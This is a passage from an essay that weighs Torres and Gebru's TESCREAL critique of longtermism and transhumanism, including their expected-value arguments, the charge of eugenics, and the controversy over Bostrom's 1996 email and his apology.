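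Torres told Sirius that transhumanists' interest in the posthuman future was at first "bound up with their own fate as individuals". In Torres's account, they didn't realize how large the future could be and shift their moral emphasis toward it until the 2000s. The essay dates from the middle of that decade, but its concerns are closer to those of the earlier period.

Torres's more serious objection concerns the later way of thinking. Longtermists can care about the deaths of eight billion people and still think that losing the future would be far worse. In Current Affairs, Torres uses an example from the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill. Suppose that 10<sup>14</sup> people are still to be born. Cutting the risk of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point, or 10<sup>−8</sup>, then saves an expected 10<sup>14</sup> × 10<sup>−8</sup> = 10<sup>6</sup> lives. Torres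 imagines Greaves and MacAskill with one button that would make this cut and another that would save a million living people. Torres says that, by their own reasoning, they would have to flip a coin to choose between the two.

In an extract from a 2021 essay, *Against longtermism*, Torres warns that putting "the fulfilment of humanity’s supposed potential above all else" could make extreme harm to actual people more likely. Brennan replies that Torres may really be objecting to analytic moral philosophy, which is full of repugnant thought experiments, such as whether you should tell the truth to a Nazi at your door about the Jews in your basement.

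This is a fair point about the style of argument, but it doesn't refute the objection. Greaves and MacAskill also use such calculations to compare ways of spending money. According to Torres, they estimate that, on one assumption about the size of the future, each $100 spent on making superintelligence safe is worth as much as saving a trillion lives. Readers who find the two buttons repugnant have reason to distrust that comparison too.

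### Longtermism without posthumans

Defenders of longtermism have replied that Torres confuses it with techno-utopianism. Longtermism doesn't specify what the long-run future should contain, so someone who hopes that ordinary humans will farm and raise families on Earth for another million years can be a longtermist.

If ten billion people were born every century, 10<sup>14</sup> people would be born in a million years. Greaves and MacAskill use that figure in their example, so their argument could hold without any posthumans, digital minds or space colonies.

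Defenders also accuse Torres of quoting selectively. In Current Affairs, Torres quotes Bostrom as calling the reduction of existential risk "priority number one, two, three, and four", but Bostrom's sentence begins "For standard utilitarians". Bostrom was explaining what follows from the utilitarian view that we should bring about the greatest total well-being, not telling everyone else to adopt that view.

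Torres's case rests more on what longtermism's founders hope for than on how longtermism is defined. According to Torres, the potential that longtermists want to fulfill involves replacing humanity with a superior posthuman species, colonizing the universe and filling it with simulated people. Ord's remark about squandering our legacy is evidence for part of this, and digital minds do make up most of the population in the largest estimates of how many people could exist in the future. Torres also argues that biological bodies could not survive the journey between galaxies, so anyone who wants an intergalactic civilization needs digital beings to build it.

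That is a reasonable criticism of the founders' hopes, and of anyone who treats those hopes as part of longtermism. Longtermism could be defensible even if all those hopes were foolish. It would still face the objection about the two buttons, which has nothing to do with posthumans.

### Whether warnings about AI depend on a posthuman future

Torres wrote the 2023 article in response to a statement from the Center for AI Safety, a research organization, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton. Torres grants that not all the signatories were TESCREALists, but argues that the TESCREAL worldview is the main impetus for such statements.

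Even if that is true of the statement's origins, a person can have good reason to sign it without caring about posthumans or anyone else who doesn't yet exist. Suppose she thinks AI could well take over within three years. Most people alive today expect to live that long. If a takeover had even a 1% chance of killing all eight billion of them, the expected number of deaths would be 80 million.

In 2002, Bostrom also described a superintelligence with badly chosen goals that "lead it to annihilate humankind", for instance by turning the solar system into a giant calculating device. He listed this under "bangs", his category for the extinction of intelligent life, although in Torres's terms the machine would be our successor and the extinction would not be final.

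Beliefs about a posthuman future matter more to whether anyone should build superintelligent AI at all. Someone who cares only about people now alive might accept some risk to get it sooner, if she expected it to cure the diseases that would otherwise kill them. A person most concerned with the distant future has reason to be more patient, because losing that future would be far worse than delaying it by decades.

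Torres writes that TESCREALists think we probably need artificial general intelligence to create utopia, so there is "only one way forward", however dangerous. Anyone who believes this has a reason to oppose a permanent ban on the technology, and most people worried about AI do not share that reason.

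## The charge of eugenics and of a single bundle of beliefs

In their 2024 *First Monday* paper, Gebru and Torres also argue that the ambition to build artificial general intelligence comes from eugenics by way of transhumanism.

Francis Galton coined the word "eugenics" in 1883. Torres explains in Truthdig's *Longtermism and Eugenics* that "positive" eugenics meant encouraging people with admired traits to have more children, for instance through the "fitter family" contests of the early twentieth-century United States. "Negative" eugenics meant preventing other people from having children. California sterilized about 20,000 people between 1909 and the 1970s, and the Nazis studied its program.

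Gebru and Torres divide this history into two waves, according to Anuja Jaiswal, who summarized the paper for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute in 2025. First-wave eugenicists could work only over generations. The second wave began in the 1990s, when biotechnology made it seem possible to improve people within a single generation. Gebru and Torres place the TESCREAL ideologies in the second wave, and they think the quest for "a superior being akin to a machine-god" continues the same project.

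### The evidence for a link with eugenics

Part of the evidence is historical and depends heavily on Julian Huxley, who promoted transhumanism and was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. In Truthdig's *Nick Bostrom, Longtermism, and the Eternal Return of Eugenics*, Torres compares Huxley's hope that humanity would consciously fulfill "its real destiny" with Toby Ord's talk of fulfilling our potential. Torres adds that Huxley, after watching the rise of Nazism, came to believe that eugenicists should reject racism.

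Huxley was a leading eugenicist who helped to create transhumanism, but that doesn't show that today's AI companies are carrying out his program. A machine that could do any kind of mental work would be worth a great deal of money, so someone who had never heard of Huxley could still want to build one.

Gebru and Torres also point to overlapping communities and shared funders. They associate Sam Altman and Elon Musk with several of the seven ideologies. They say that both men, Peter Thiel, Dustin Moskovitz and other current and former billionaires have together put tens of billions of dollars into the bundle. Rich funders can spread a goal among people who don't share their philosophy, because they decide which projects get started. But their influence would connect AGI to eugenics only if their own goals were eugenic.

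The evidence about attitudes is meant to fill that gap, and most of it concerns intelligence. Torres quotes Zoe Cremer, a critic of effective altruism, who reports that surveys in that community sometimes ask for members' IQs. Torres also notes that Anders Sandberg, a longtime collaborator of Bostrom's, and the philosopher Julian Savulescu linked IQ to poverty and crime using data from *The Bell Curve*. That 1994 book by Richard Herrnstein and Charles Murray is notorious for suggesting that genes partly explain racial differences in IQ.

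Other scholars share the concern about intelligence. *The Problem with Intelligence* (Cave, 2020) connects the history of intelligence testing, eugenics and colonialism to the ethics of AI. Bender (2026) calls human intelligence "an ill-defined concept, based on race science". Quinn (2026), in *Disabling Intelligences*, recommends a book on the legacies of eugenics as a corrective to hype and doom about AI.

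This history is a good reason to distrust any ranking of minds on a single scale. But many people value intelligence without wanting to control who has children, and Torres acknowledges that not every effective altruist or longtermist holds the views in question. Torres also quotes the World Transhumanist Association's guide, mostly written by Bostrom, which says that transhumanists "strongly reject the racialist and classist assumptions" of the old eugenics, but Torres thinks the evidence suggests the opposite.

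Gebru and Torres also argue that nobody can properly test a system that is supposed to do everything, because its makers haven't specified what it should and should not be used for. They would rather engineers built systems with well-defined purposes. This is one of the paper's main arguments, and whether it is right does not depend on the history of Huxley and eugenics.

### What Bostrom wrote about fertility, embryos and race

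In his 2002 paper on existential risks, Bostrom listed "dysgenic" pressures among the ways humanity might permanently lose its chance of becoming posthuman. Eugenicists used "dysgenic" for trends they thought would make the human stock worse. Bostrom suggested that civilization might depend on having enough intellectually talented people, and wrote that in some places people with greater intellectual achievements seemed to have fewer children. If this continued long enough, he wrote, humans might evolve into "a less brainy but more fertile species".

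Torres quotes this passage but leaves out the next part, where Bostrom pointed out that IQ scores had risen dramatically over the past century. He added that parents might soon be able to choose genes that correlate with intellectual capacity, and that natural evolution was probably too slow for the trend described in the passage to matter.

So Bostrom did not think the danger was serious, but he included it in a catalog of possible disasters without mentioning what eugenicists had done in the name of the same worry. Torres says that in a 2017 book chapter, Bostrom and Sandberg repeated the claim that IQ and fertility are negatively correlated. They cited three papers from the 1970s and 1980s, one of which reported that nonwhite people had lower test scores and more children.

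Bostrom's 2014 paper with Carl Shulman, another researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, is about selecting embryos for intelligence. In the most ambitious version, as Torres describes it, scientists would pick the embryos with the most promising genetic markers, use stem cells to create new embryos from them, and repeat the process ten times. This could raise IQ by up to 130 points.

The most damaging item is an email Bostrom sent to the Extropians' mailing list in 1996, as a 23-year-old graduate student. He asserted in crude terms that Black people are less intelligent than white people, said he thought this was true, and used a racial slur to illustrate how others would hear the remark. He published *Apology for an Old Email* in January 2023, after learning that someone had been searching the archive. In it he wrote that he "completely" repudiated the email, that it did not accurately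 represent his views "then or now", and that he had apologized within 24 hours of sending it.

Torres objects that Bostrom never withdrew the claim about intelligence. Bostrom blamed unequal access to education, nutrition and health care for some disparities in cognitive capacity. He wrote that the question of whether genes also contribute to differences between groups was not his area of expertise, and he left the debate to others. Torres concludes that Bostrom probably still believes what he wrote in 1996.

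That conclusion goes beyond the evidence, since Bostrom declined to answer the question rather than answering yes. But it was a poor question to leave open in an apology for that particular email. Oxford investigated. According to the extract Bostrom posted with the apology, the university told him in August 2023 that "we do not consider you to be a racist" and that it thought his apology was sincere.

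We can't learn much from these texts about the essay on posthumans, in which Bostrom does not discuss race or birth rates. The embryo paper is the most relevant, because greater cognition is one way of becoming posthuman. But choosing one embryo over another leads to the birth of a different child rather than making anyone more intelligent, so it can't give existing people the benefits that Bostrom argues for in the essay.

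### Whether the essay is a case for eugenics

*What is eugenics?* (2026), whose author resists applying the word to embryo selection in general, offers a test based on whether a proposal is concerned with the future genetic stock and whether it would restrict the reproduction of people considered genetically inferior, by stigma or by force. Bostrom's essay meets neither criterion, because it is about how a living person might gain new capacities and proposes no limits on who may have children.

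But this test may be too narrow. The "fitter family" contests did not forcibly restrict anyone's reproduction, and most people would still call them eugenic. Critics can reasonably ask whether the essay shares other features with eugenics, starting with its ranking of lives.

Bostrom does rank lives, by how well they go for the people living them. He writes that an 80-year life full of joy, friendship and achievement is more valuable than the life of someone who dies painfully at 15 after extreme poverty and isolation. The same judgment is a reason to cure the sick and feed the poor. Eugenicists went further, from thinking that some lives go badly to thinking that some people are worth less. Bostrom rules out that step by assuming equal moral status, but he assumes it only "for present purposes". He doesn't argue for it, or explain how ordinary people would keep their equal standing among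 far more capable beings.

Some critics also see transhumanism as ableist, or prejudiced against disabled people. *Transhumanism is Eugenics for Educated White Liberals* (2023), a post on the blog Biopolitical Philosophy, calls it "newgenics" on these grounds. Bostrom's essay only partly supports this charge. When he discusses paraplegia, he trusts paraplegic people's view of their own lives over able-bodied people's more pessimistic guesses. But he also assumes that greater capacities normally make a life better, and a critic of ableism could ask who decided which capacities count.

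A charge of class prejudice does concern the essay directly. Without naming the essay, Torres quotes the passage in which the character gives up pub talk about football for the company of more serious friends, then cites Joshua Schuster and Derek Woods, who write in their book *Calamity Theory* that "the class snobbery here is tremendous". They have a point, because Bostrom says that the character's life has improved "by any reasonable criteria", and someone who loves football and the pub might reasonably disagree. This is a fault in his picture of a better life, but looking down on other people's hobbies is very different from stopping them from having children.

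Bostrom lists free and competent choice among the conditions that best preserve a person's identity. His defenders can point to this, but it offers weaker protection than it seems to, because he is explaining when someone would remain the same person, not what governments may do to their citizens.

Bostrom comes closer to setting a moral limit in his reply to a different objection, where he says that his conclusion applies only to posthuman capacities that people obtain in "non-Faustian" ways, without deeply immoral means that might taint the result. Forced enhancement would presumably fail this condition. But he treats the question of whether humanity could become posthuman without such means as outside the paper's scope.

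### Liberal eugenics

Philosophers use "liberal eugenics" for the view that parents, rather than the state, should be free to choose genetic traits for their children. Nicholas Agar, who opposes radical enhancement, defended a moderate version in his 2004 book *Liberal Eugenics*. Torres counts transhumanism as an example of liberal eugenics and argues that the old eugenics and the new are "really not so different in practice".

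In the 2023 apology, Bostrom says that he does not support eugenics "as the term is commonly understood". He notes that some bioethicists use the word broadly enough to cover letting parents who use in vitro fertilization screen their embryos, which is already established practice in the United States and the United Kingdom. He favors wide parental choice, including for some enhancements, but would oppose some uses. His view of embryo selection can therefore fairly be called liberal eugenics in the philosophers' sense, though the label doesn't show that the view is wrong.

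Torres's comparison is strongest where free choices add up to social pressure. Suppose employers came to prefer people with enhanced memories. No law would require anyone to take the treatment, but people who refused could lose their jobs to people who accepted, and parents would feel the same pressure on behalf of their children. If only the rich could afford the treatment, their advantages would grow. Bostrom sets aside social consequences at the start of the essay and offers no answer to this problem.

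Enhancement could give rich children an advantage and put pressure on other parents. This is a serious objection, but "eugenics" is a poor name for it, since expensive private tutoring has the same effects and nobody calls that eugenics. The word fits better when people are choosing which children will be born, and fits badly when an adult takes a drug to stay healthy at 130, the kind of case where Bostrom's argument is strongest.

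### Shared premises and shared beliefs

Gebru and Torres also claim that the seven ideologies belong together. Brennan accepts part of this. Marc Andreessen thinks that anyone who delays AI is responsible for the deaths of sick and starving people it could have saved. Eliezer Yudkowsky wants an indefinite pause because he expects artificial general intelligence to wipe out humanity. Yet both assume that human minds are not unique, that the future will soon become very strange, and that humanity's intelligent descendants should spread across the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who would seem to a medieval peasant to agree about a great deal, such as voting and the right to criticize those in power. The term "TESCREAL" can help outsiders notice what such opponents take for granted.

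Brennan complains that Torres treats everyone who holds one of these beliefs as if they held all the rest. Brennan writes that it is "not uncommon" for an effective altruist to worry about advanced AI without accepting transhumanism, but gives no figures for how many do.

Eli Sennesh and James Hughes, the sociologist whose letter appeared with Bostrom's reply to Agar, defend the movements in *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL* (2023). They compare the critique to a conspiracy theory and object that it overlooks the long history of futurism on the political left.

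Gebru and Torres can accept that many people hold only some of these beliefs. As Jaiswal reports, they argue that TESCREAL ideologies drive the race to build AGI even though not everyone in it subscribes to them. On this account, the beliefs that matter are those of the people who found the organizations and fund the work. A researcher with no interest in posthumans might still work at an organization founded or funded by someone who wants to create them.

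Mollie Gleiberman makes a similar argument about effective altruism alone in *Effective Altruism and the Strategic Ambiguity of "Doing Good"* (2023). Gleiberman argues that the movement's messages to the public and newcomers were mainly about global poverty, while its core members had from the beginning pursued an agenda about AI and existential risk that came from transhumanists such as Bostrom and Yudkowsky.

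If Gleiberman is right, transhumanists had far more influence on effective altruism than most of its donors realized. This would help explain why the movement funded AI safety, but it wouldn't show whether the money was well spent. Nor would it mean the movement's other work was a front. Brennan notes that large effective altruist funders such as Open Philanthropy generally support both charities that mainly help people alive today and charities that mainly help future people.

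The origin of an idea doesn't determine whether it is true. Galton also developed correlation and regression, but using them doesn't make medical researchers eugenicists. Bostrom similarly writes in a footnote to the essay that everyone alive today owes their existence to thousands of years of "warfare, plunder, and rape", but that this doesn't make human capacities worthless.

An idea's history can still be a reason to re-examine it, especially if people accepted it without much thought. If AI researchers inherited from IQ testers the assumption that intelligence is a single quantity, they should check whether it is. The answer depends on how minds and machines work, not on who first made the assumption.
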